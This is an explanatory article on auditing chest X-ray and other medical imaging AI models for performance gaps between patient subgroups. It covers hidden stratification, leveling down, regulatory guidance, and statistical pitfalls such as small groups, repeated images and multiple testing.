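In a test set where 7.1% of patients are Black, as in CheXpert, an overall accuracy of 93% is mathematically compatible with an accuracy of 1.4% for Black patients. No realistic model would fail so completely, because disease looks similar enough across groups that a model which works for most patients usually works to some degree for the rest. But this expectation is based on knowledge about the disease, and the overall accuracy figure adds almost no further assurance for small groups.

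Errors among sick patients affect the overall figure even less. Suppose 10,000 patients include 1,000 from group B, and 10% of every group is sick. A model that misses half of group B's sick patients makes 50 errors there, which lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point. That is about the margin of error for an accuracy of 93% measured on this many patients. A larger test set would shrink the margin of error, but the loss would still be only half a point.

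A small improvement among healthy patients can also offset the loss. Lowering the false positive rate among the 9,000 healthy patients from 5.0% to 4.4% would remove about 50 errors. A developer who compared two versions of the model by accuracy would see almost no difference, although one of them missed half of group B's sick patients. Overall sensitivity, however, would fall by five points, because it counts only the 1,000 sick patients.

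### Errors that cost different amounts

The invented pneumonia classifier described earlier missed 20 of 100 sick patients and raised 90 false alarms among 900 healthy ones, so its accuracy was 89%. A second model that missed 60 of the sick patients and raised 40 false alarms would have an accuracy of 90%. If a missed pneumonia does as much harm as ten false alarms, the first model's errors do as much harm as 290 false alarms and the second's as much as 640. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend using the health benefit of detecting the disease to choose the balance between misses and false alarms.

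Two groups can have the same accuracy but different kinds of error, which matters when some errors do more harm than others. AUROC does not reveal these differences either, because it does not depend on the decision threshold.

In another invented example, the model's scores follow bell curves, and in both groups sick patients score two standard deviations higher on average than healthy ones. All of group B's scores are one standard deviation lower than group A's. The groups are the same size, and half of each group is sick. The developers use the average score as the threshold for everyone.

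| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model misses 31% of the sick patients in group B and 7% in group A, even though its accuracy and AUROC are the same in both groups. Label bias against group B could cause this gap by lowering the scores the model gives that group's patients.

The AUROC over all patients is 0.90, which also gives little sign of trouble. It is calculated partly from pairs of patients from different groups. The sick patient scores higher in 98% of pairs where the sick patient is from group A and the healthy one from group B, but in only 76% of pairs where the groups are reversed. The high and low figures largely cancel out. A small group also has very little influence on the overall AUROC. If group B makes up 10% of both the sick and the healthy patients,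 only 1% of all pairs compare two patients from group B.

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found a similar pattern in real chest X-ray models. In these studies, the models had comparable AUROCs for Black and White patients, but at a shared threshold they were less sensitive for Black patients and raised more false alarms for White patients.

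Their own experiment tested whether developers could reduce such differences without changing AUROC much. In each batch of training images, their method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It adds a penalty when those patients' scores overlap with those of patients with the opposite label. To measure disparity, they divide the lowest group sensitivity by the highest, do the same for the false positive rate, and subtract the average of the two ratios from 1. Groups with equal rates score 0, and the two groups in the table above would score 0.52.

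On 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images, the disparity under standard training was 0.335 between age groups, 0.316 between racial groups and 0.112 between the sexes. The penalty roughly halved these figures, to 0.153, 0.174 and 0.054, but lowered average AUROC by only 0.007, from 0.749. Average AUROC is therefore a poor indicator of whether such disparities exist.

### Subtypes that nobody labeled

An average can also obscure groups that aren't demographic. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) introduced the term hidden stratification for unrecognized subsets of cases within a single label. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumors, in the center and at the edges of the lung. A model may detect some of these much better than others, and nobody can measure the difference if the labels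 don't distinguish them.

One study examined a pneumothorax model that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labeled the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When it flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there was not. The overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model performed worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

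The published figures are not fully consistent. If both kinds of case were compared with the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77, which is 0.91. The figures may come from slightly different sets of images, but this is unlikely to explain the 0.17 gap between the two kinds of case.

Accuracy can also be lower for subtle disease. A model for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. Sensitivity was 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 fractures of the neck of the thigh bone. The figure for subtle fractures is uncertain because it depends on only about four missed cases. Still, a rare subtype has little effect on the overall figure. If the model had missed all 38 subtle fractures, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

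Label quality can also differ between subtypes. A radiologist who reviewed images from MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal, found that 92% of the images with fractures were labeled abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A model trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.98 for images with surgical hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Degenerative disease is also harder to see than a metal implant, so the weak labels probably explain only part of the gap.

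They describe three ways to look for hidden subtypes:

- **Schema completion.** Clinicians list the relevant subtypes in advance and label the test set accordingly. This is slow, and they can still overlook a subtype.
- **Error auditing.** A clinician examines the model's mistakes for patterns, as in the chest drain example. Rare but dangerous subtypes are easy to miss.
- **Algorithmic measurement.** Software sorts the test cases into clusters by the model's internal representations, and people examine the clusters with many errors.

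The clustering worked for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA it hardly separated the subtypes. One possible reason is that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes. The feature that explains the errors may therefore be missing from the representations being clustered.

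Comparing recorded groups such as men and women can also miss failures, because the relevant subtypes may not match any recorded attribute (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). In a study of mammograms, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern of breast tissue) raised the risk that a model would miss an abnormality, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, so an audit by race alone would probably have found nothing wrong. Two groups with similar average results can also each contain patients for whom the model works badly. *DuetMoE* (2026) tries to address this by also improving results for the worst-served patients within each group.

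Weak supervision makes such failures more likely. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, explains that training a model on labels for whole microscope slides, such as "cancer present", leads it to learn the common forms of the disease and fail on rare or aggressive ones.

### Why equal results are not enough

Comparing groups does not reveal label errors that harm every group equally, as in the mammogram experiment, but measuring overall sensitivity against expert labels can. The overall figure is also the most precise one available because it uses every test patient.

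A small gap can even result from making the model worse. Here are three invented models, tested on the same patients as before:

| Model | Group A (90%) | Group B (10%) | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 75% | 93% | 20 points |
| Leveled down | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| Leveled up | 94% | 85% | 93.1% | 9 points |

The leveled-down model is the best of the three if judged by the gap alone, although it is worse for both groups than the original. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for methods that equalize performance by reducing it for better-served groups, without benefiting the others. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes the extreme case, in which a model that guesses at random treats all groups equally but is useless.

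Leveling down is most likely when the diagnosis is harder to make in one group. Petersen and colleagues explain that even an ideal model would then perform better in the other group, so a method that forces equal error rates has to make the model worse in that group.

Zhang and colleagues observed leveling down in chest X-ray classifiers. They trained models to predict "No Finding" with three methods that penalize differences between groups, and gradually increased the penalty. With a large penalty, the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate disappeared, but AUROC dropped substantially and no group improved on any measure. Of the nine methods they compared, none improved results for the worst-off group more than sampling all groups equally often during training. The test labels came from the CheXpert labeler, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain, but label errors alone are unlikely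 to explain a large drop in AUROC for every group.

They therefore suggest judging models by the performance of the worst-off group, an approach known as minimax fairness. By this criterion, the leveled-up model in the table ranks first and the leveled-down model ranks last. However, a model can also score better when every other group does worse, as long as the worst-off group gains.

Developers can narrow a gap between groups without leveling down, which means lowering accuracy for the better-served group. *FairGen* (2026), a method that adds computer-generated images to the training data, narrowed a gap between men and women mainly by raising the AUROC for men from 0.71 to 0.74. Some competitions now reward both accuracy and consistency across groups. In *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 21 teams submitted software for breast MRI scans, and the organizers'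 score combined accuracy with consistency across age, menopausal status and breast density. The results showed a trade-off between the two.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The most detailed official US advice on this subject is still a draft. FDA published the guidance in January 2025 and marked it as not for implementation, and its recommendations will not be binding even when it is final. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

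The draft covers several of the weaknesses described above. FDA recommends that manufacturers:

- report performance with confidence intervals for important subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment
- repeat the subgroup analysis for each threshold at which users can operate the device
- test on data from sites that did not supply training data, with at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be enough
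- explain who set the reference labels and by what criteria, and have annotators work without knowing one another's decisions
- write the analysis plan before the test begins

If a patient characteristic such as race is missing from the data, the manufacturer should explain why and justify using the data without it. FDA adds that telling users about a significant risk for one subgroup may not be enough to control that risk.

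The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, will require high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers will have to examine the data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination, and the rules on data management explicitly cover labeling. AI is classified as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification, or a safety component of one. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

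Reporting guidelines apply to research papers and datasets and have no legal force. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, calls for researchers to report performance in key subgroups and whether they determined the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups. The second item directly addresses label bias. STANDING Together, an international initiative, recommends that creators of health datasets document whom the data represent and any known biases.

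Few public documents meet these standards. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined 692 devices authorized up to 2023 and found that only 3.6% of the approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity. The share with published results by race cannot be higher than that, although manufacturers may have submitted unpublished analyses to the FDA.

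Published studies report subgroup results only slightly more often. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, searched for studies of bias in diagnostic AI and assessed 250 in full. Of these, 92 (37%) had no results by demographic group or by a physical trait such as skin tone. The share without such results is probably higher across all medical AI research, because the search selected papers that mentioned both bias and a demographic attribute.

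The review scored the 87 remaining publications on ten items needed to interpret a fairness result, and the average score was 4.6. The average somewhat understates the quality of the original studies, because some of the 87 were reviews or methods papers to which not every item applied. Only seven publications described monitoring for differences between groups after deployment, when the mix of patients may no longer match the test set.

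## How a subgroup audit is carried out

To report results by subgroup, developers have to decide which errors to count, for which patients and at which threshold. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that these choices influence an audit's results and therefore its conclusions. Auditors should make them before seeing any results, because someone who has seen the results can pick the groups and thresholds that support a particular conclusion.

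### Choosing the harm

An audit should count the errors that hurt patients in the model's intended use. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers triage, where software decides whose X-ray a doctor sees first. If the model calls a sick patient healthy, the patient waits. Naming the wrong disease is probably less harmful, because a doctor still sees the patient and can correct the mistake. The paper therefore measures the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a finding whom the model calls free of findings.

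Their models predicted the "No Finding" label, for which a positive output means healthy, so the underdiagnosis rate is the false positive rate of that label. Comparing audits requires checking which label each one used, because a high false positive rate means missed disease for "No Finding" but false alarms for pneumonia.

They also measured the opposite error, classifying healthy patients as sick. If a model makes more random mistakes in one group, both error rates are higher there. If it tends to classify patients in that group as healthy, underdiagnosis rises and the opposite error falls. An auditor who measures only underdiagnosis cannot tell these two cases apart.

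### Choosing the groups

Auditors usually compare the model's performance across groups defined by a single recorded attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, and then across combinations of attributes, because a model can work acceptably on average for women and for Hispanic patients but fail many Hispanic women.

Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of patients in each subgroup. The chest X-ray test data in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) included 552 Hispanic or Latino patients. If half of them are women and 10% of those women have pneumonia, there are about 28 patients for measuring the model's sensitivity to pneumonia in this subgroup. Splitting them into four age bands would leave about seven in each.

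Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted groups with 15 or fewer members. Omitting such small groups avoids meaningless figures, but Lum, Zhang and Bower warn in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that it can further marginalize the people in them. *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes estimating a small group's performance with a statistical model instead of from that group's cases alone. These estimates are more precise but depend on the model's assumptions.

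Datasets often lack the patient attributes an audit needs. ChestX-ray14 includes only age and sex. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack them. An audit by race then covers sicker patients than the hospital usually treats. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that results by group may be invalid for such selected data unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

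The best solution is to get the attributes from other records, as the CheXpert Plus release did for race and insurance at Stanford. If that isn't possible, auditors can infer them from the images. *Beyond Metadata* describes CAPRA, a method that predicts attributes such as age band, sex and image quality. It corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of patients whose attributes are known. CAPRA audits one attribute at a time because combining attributes leaves too few patients in each subgroup.

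Errors in the inferred attributes can make a gap between subgroups look smaller than it is. Suppose that sensitivity is 90% for men and 70% for women, that the two groups are equally large, and that software infers sex correctly 80% of the time. The patients classified as men are then 80% men and 20% women, so their sensitivity is 86%. For those classified as women, it is 74%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points instead of the true 20.

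Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024), in *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, sorted X-rays into clusters of similar images instead of predicting patients' attributes. The clusters separated patients well by sex: one CheXpert cluster was 2% female and another 98%. They separated patients poorly by age, and in the NIH data no cluster represented patients over 70. About a quarter of the CheXpert images did not fit into any cluster, so an audit based on these clusters would miss many patients.

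### Fixing the threshold

The audit should use the same threshold as the hospital will, and developers should set it on validation data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for all groups, choosing the one that gave the highest F1 score. Lotfinia and colleagues chose the threshold at which the model detected the finding in 80% of the validation images that had it.

The choice of threshold can change which gap looks serious. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, sensitivity was 93% in group A and 69% in group B, and the false positive rates were 31% and 7%. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises sensitivity to 99% and 93%, which shrinks the gap from 24 points to 6. It also raises the false positive rates to 69% and 31%, which widens their gap from 24 points to 38.

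### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Besides sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUROC, auditors can compare two further measures, each with a weakness of its own:

| Measure | What it shows about a group | Weakness in comparisons |
|---|---|---|

| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are sick | Falls when the disease is rarer |
| Calibration | Whether patients with a given score have the risk it states | The usual error measure is biased by group size |

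Sutariya and Petersen (2025) explain in *meval* that the expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, changes with the number of test patients even if the model's calibration stays the same. They also advise against comparing F1 scores between groups, because F1 depends on how common the disease is.

The positive predictive value, also called precision, matters to a doctor deciding what to do about a flagged patient. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B have a disease, and the model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups. The last column shows what would have to change in group B for the predictive values to match.

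| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Sick patients flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |

When the error rates are equal in both groups, 80% of flagged patients in group A are sick, compared with 50% in group B. Equalizing these predictive values without changing sensitivity would require a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

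Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general rule while studying scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With p for the disease rate and PPV for the positive predictive value,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and sensitivity but different disease rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives.

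Calibration leads to a similar conflict, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves. If a model is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's disease rate. Let y be the average score of sick patients and x that of healthy patients, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. For the groups in the table,

0.5 = 0.5y + 0.5x and 0.2 = 0.2y + 0.8x.

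The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the disease rates differ, a calibrated but imperfect model therefore cannot give the two groups equal average scores among sick patients and also among healthy patients.

Auditors therefore have to decide which measure should be equal across subgroups, and should base that decision on the harm they chose to examine at the start. For triage, the measure is the underdiagnosis rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that it should be equal even when disease rates differ, because a missed diagnosis harms a sick patient however rare the disease is in that patient's group.

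### Uncertainty from small groups

A group's measured error rate differs from its true rate because the test set contains only some of the patients the model could encounter. For a true rate r and n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

If the true rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points with 37 cases and 2.5 points with 1,000. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had only 37 cases for estimating underdiagnosis in patients over 80 in the NIH dataset, so a measured rate of 20% could easily reflect a true rate of 10% or 30%.

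Their published confidence intervals do not reflect this uncertainty. They trained each model five times with different random starting points and calculated the intervals from the five results on the same test patients. Such intervals show how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with other patients.

The simple formula fails when a small group has very few errors. With no errors in 37 cases, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for rates, runs from 0% to about 9%.

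### Gaps that arise by chance

Auditors often summarize an audit by the gap between the best and worst groups. This gap is almost always above zero, even if the model works equally well for every group, because chance raises some groups' measured rates and lowers others'. If true sensitivity is 80% in every group and each group has 100 sick patients, the expected gap is about 4.5 points with two groups, 8 points with four and 12 points with ten. A model therefore tends to look more unfair when audited by an attribute with many categories, such as language, than by one with few, such as sex.

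Lum and colleagues examined six common summaries of differences between groups, and all six exaggerated the differences. In one simulation, a model's true accuracy was 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. Chance alone gives the groups' measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Auditors can correct the variance by subtracting the amount that sampling error is expected to add.

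Confidence intervals need a further correction. Auditors often calculate them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test data. The test data already contain chance differences between groups, and each new draw adds more. In simulations where the groups had equal accuracy, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 repetitions. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of chance, more than 99% of the intervals contained it. On the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals showed differences in sensitivity by race and age, but the corrected ones included zero.

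### Several images of one patient

Many patients have several X-rays, and a model tends to make the same mistake on all of them. Suppose a group has 100 healthy patients with ten images each, and the model makes the same decision on all ten of a patient's images. For a false positive rate of 20%, the margin of error is 2.5 points if the auditor treats the 1,000 images as independent. The correct margin is 7.8 points, because there are only 100 independent cases.

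Lotfinia and colleagues therefore resample whole patients, with the following procedure for testing a gap:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with repeats, until the sample has as many patients as the original. Include all images of each patient, and do this 1,000 times.
2. In each sample, calculate every group's rate and subtract the group's rate in the full test set. The remainder is due to chance.
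3. Subtract the smallest remainder from the largest to get a gap that chance alone produced.
4. Count how many of these 1,000 chance gaps are at least as large as the real gap. If fewer than about 5% are, the real gap is statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests.

Recorded race was shuffled among patients to check the method of resampling patients, so that any remaining gap between the races was due to chance. A good test should then find a significant gap about 5% of the time. Resampling patients found a significant gap in the model's false positive rate in 5.2% of tests, while counting images as independent found one in 52%. For AUROC, the figures were 6.2% and 13.3%. An audit that ignores repeated images from the same patient can therefore report many gaps in the false positive rate that are due to chance.

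### Many comparisons

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model treats all groups equally. Two corrections for this are common.

The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here only the smallest p-value passes, because the next one, 0.02, is greater than 0.0167. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It compares the p-values with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and all four pass. Holm–Bonferroni suits an audit in which one false alarm would do serious harm, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems that someone will investigate further.

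An audit that runs fewer tests needs a smaller correction for multiple testing. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combined groups, and comparing every pair would take 780 tests. The meval toolbox, free software by Sutariya and Petersen, instead compares each group with a complementary group, which takes 40 tests. For women under 25, the complementary group is men aged 25 and over. This comparison leaves out men under 25 and women aged 25 and over, so a gap could be due to sex, age or both.

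The toolbox needs only a table of the model's predictions, the reference labels and the patients' attributes. The user sets a minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine. The toolbox then tests each gap by randomly reassigning patients to groups many times, and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

### Finding failing groups that nobody listed

Auditors can also look for failing groups that match no recorded attribute by clustering the test images, as in the pneumothorax study described earlier.

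In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) audited a CheXpert model that detects an enlarged heart. They grouped 22,281 test images into 15 clusters using the model's predictions and a general-purpose image model's encodings. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes. They then checked which attributes were unusually common in each cluster. Camera view and medical devices such as tubes explained more of the clusters than race or sex did.

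The wider range partly reflects how the groups were formed. In the worst cluster, the model flagged almost everyone, sick or healthy. Clustering on the model's predictions tends to produce such a group, and its sensitivity and false positive rate are both high because of how it was selected. Its lower AUROC, 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall, is also partly due to this selection, since patients with similar scores are harder to rank. The clusters that could not be explained from the records are more useful. Two clusters of X-rays with medical devices had similar attributes but sensitivities of 39% and 15%, which gives radiologists a specific set of images to examine.

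*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* clusters images by their balance of broad shapes and fine detail, which depends partly on the X-ray machine and its settings. The clustering doesn't use a model's predictions or encodings. AUROC varied more across these clusters than across random ones with the same sizes and disease rates, in some cases almost twice as much, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, doctors may find clusters defined this way hard to interpret.

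Groups that fail because of bad training labels appear to be the hardest to find. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) deliberately created three kinds of failure in small MIMIC-CXR models and tested whether software could find them. They scored each search by the share of its ten top-ranked cases from the group they had made fail.

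| Cause of the failure | Best search | All errors, without clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Too few lateral X-rays of sick patients in training | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Medical devices that were misleadingly linked to the diagnosis | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 30% of positive labels flipped for frontal X-rays | 0.74 | 0.67 |

For the flipped labels, only three of the seven combinations of images, reports and recorded attributes did better than a list of all the model's errors. The models were trained on just 1,000 images and tested on 300, and the searches improved when the failing group made up more of the test set, so larger audits may do better.

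When auditors search many clusters, the model will appear to perform poorly on some of them by chance. Auditors should confirm poor performance on new patients from the same group before they treat it as a real failure.

### What could explain a gap

An audit alone cannot show why a gap exists. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 85% for men and 70% for women. The disease may be harder to see in women's images, the training labels may have missed more sick women, or more of the women may have been X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. The reference labels may also be less accurate for women, in which case the gap may not be real.

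Auditors can test some explanations for a gap between subgroups by comparing similar patients. Lotfinia and colleagues examined 117 chest X-ray classifiers. In 116 of them, false positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups within hospitals. But 81% of the X-rays from Medicare patients came from people aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid. When they compared insurance groups within the same age band, only 18 classifiers still had a significant difference. Part of that drop may be because smaller groups make real gaps harder to detect. Still, the median difference was 0.063, close to the 0.054 expected by chance.

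Pfohl and colleagues recommend a weighted comparison that works with many patient characteristics. Suppose a model is right for 95% of young patients and 80% of old ones, and half of all patients are old, so overall accuracy is 87.5%. In group B, 80% are old. Reweighting all patients to match group B's age mix gives an expected accuracy of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%. If group B's actual accuracy is 83%, age accounts for the whole gap between group B and overall accuracy. If it is 78%, age doesn't explain the remaining five points.

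Such a comparison shows that the gap is associated with age, but not why the model does worse on old patients. Pfohl and colleagues note that the weighted comparison can make a badly trained model look acceptable, because it can attribute the model's faults to differences between the patients. Choosing what to adjust for requires assumptions about cause and effect that cannot be derived from the test data.

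Features unrelated to the group can also cause a gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen et al., 2024) argues that a model's reliance on chest drains to detect pneumothorax can explain differences in its performance between men and women. To confirm such a cause, researchers have to change one factor and hold the others fixed, as in the mammogram experiment with deliberately wrong labels.

Pfohl and colleagues also prove that even a model that makes the best possible prediction for every patient will generally perform differently across groups that differ in their characteristics or disease rates. A performance gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is unfair.

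### Deciding what to do

Before the audit, the people responsible should agree on how large a gap they would accept. Suppose the limit is five points. If the 95% interval for the gap in sensitivity runs from 8 to 14 points, they should act. If it runs from −2 to 3 points, the gap is within the limit. If it runs from −4 to 10 points, the result is inconclusive, although many auditors would report it as "no significant difference". With a sensitivity of around 80%, estimating the gap to within five points requires about 490 sick patients in each group. Lotfinia and colleagues' test data included only slightly more Hispanic or Latino patients than that, counting both sick and healthy.

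The kind of gap suggests where to start fixing it. If AUROC is lower in one group, the model separates that group's sick and healthy patients less well, and changing the threshold will not help. If only the error rates differ, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining the model, though they did not test whether this works.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe several drawbacks of using a separate threshold for each group. The 40 combined groups above would need 40 thresholds, many of them estimated from a handful of patients. Hospitals would have to know each patient's group, and people may not report their race consistently. Equalizing both error rates may also require making the model perform worse for some groups.

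Developers can collect more cases from the affected group, have experts relabel some of its data, or restrict the model to patients for whom it works. The best option depends on the cause, so they may need to investigate further before choosing. Lum and colleagues add that no statistic can determine whether a remaining gap is acceptable. That depends on what happens to patients when the model is wrong.

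## What chest X-ray audits found, and the dispute over why

Researchers who compare how chest X-ray models perform across patient groups keep finding gaps, some of which recur in several hospitals. They disagree about whether the cause is biased labels, differences between the patients, or the use of one decision threshold for all groups.

### Two audits of the same three datasets

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on each of the three public datasets and on all of them combined. For each label, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest group sensitivity, then averaged the gaps across labels. In MIMIC-CXR, the average gap was 7 percentage points between men and women, 10 between insurance types, 23 between racial groups and 25 between age groups. Sensitivity was lower for women than for men on 10 of 13 findings. For patients on Medicaid,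 the US public insurance for people with low incomes, it was below that of the median insurance group on 10 findings. For Hispanic patients, it was below that of the median racial group on 9.

Chance inflates some of these figures. Native American patients supplied 0.29% of the images with a recorded race, or roughly 80 test images, so very few of them could have had any one disease. In the NIH data, the model detected every emphysema case in one age group and none in another, a 100-point gap that could only occur if a group was tiny.

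The combined dataset had the smallest average gaps by sex and age. The researchers suggest this is because mixing hospitals reduces bias from data collection. The comparison is not quite fair, because the combined model covered only the eight labels that all three datasets share. One of the excluded labels, enlarged cardiomediastinum, had the largest gap between the sexes in MIMIC-CXR.

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues moved from single diseases to the "No Finding" label and the underdiagnosis rate, using 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Their 121-layer DenseNet took only the image as input, and they used the same decision threshold for all groups. Its AUROC, averaged over all labels, was between 0.81 and 0.86 on the four datasets, close to the best published results.

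In MIMIC-CXR, the model was more likely to call sick patients healthy if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The model underdiagnosed Hispanic women more than White women, for example, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The other datasets had only age and sex. The most underdiagnosed groups were:

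| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Age | Under 20 | 20 to 40 | Over 80 | Under 20 |
| Age, among women only | Under 20 | 20 to 40 | Under 20 | Under 20 |

Small numbers may explain the NIH result for age, since the oldest group had only 37 test cases for this measure. They are less likely to explain the result for sex, because 44% of the NIH images show women. The NIH data also differ in other ways. The hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, the images are all frontal views, different software produced the labels, and "No Finding" excludes a different list of diseases.

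### The argument for underdiagnosis bias

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models systematically underdiagnose patients whom the health system already serves badly. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. The labels are accurate enough in every group to show which sick patients the model misses.
2. The gaps come from the model and not from other differences between the patients.
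3. Groups with more underdiagnosis have fewer errors in the opposite direction, so the model tends to call these patients healthy and does not simply make more mistakes on them.
4. Doctors already underdiagnose the same groups, and the labels come from doctors' records, so the model has learned this bias and may amplify it.

### Were the reference labels right?

The underdiagnosis rate depends on the labels because it covers only patients whose label names a disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that the labelers could be a large source of bias and that nobody had checked how well they worked in different patient groups. The researchers also gave "No Finding" to every image without a positive disease label, so a patient whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia counted as healthy.

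*Nature Medicine* published two critical letters about the audit in 2022. One, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), pointed out that the CheXpert labeler had an F1 of only 0.76 for "No Finding" against radiologists' annotations. This means the labeler and the radiologists disagreed on 48 cases for every 76 that both marked "No Finding".

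Errors on this scale make every measured rate less reliable, but they create a gap between groups only if they differ between groups. When Zhang and colleagues checked MIMIC-CXR reports, the accuracy of "No Finding" labels differed by age but not significantly by sex or ethnicity. The objection is strongest for the age results and weaker for the results on women and Black patients. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only the software and could not detect findings that the reports left out.

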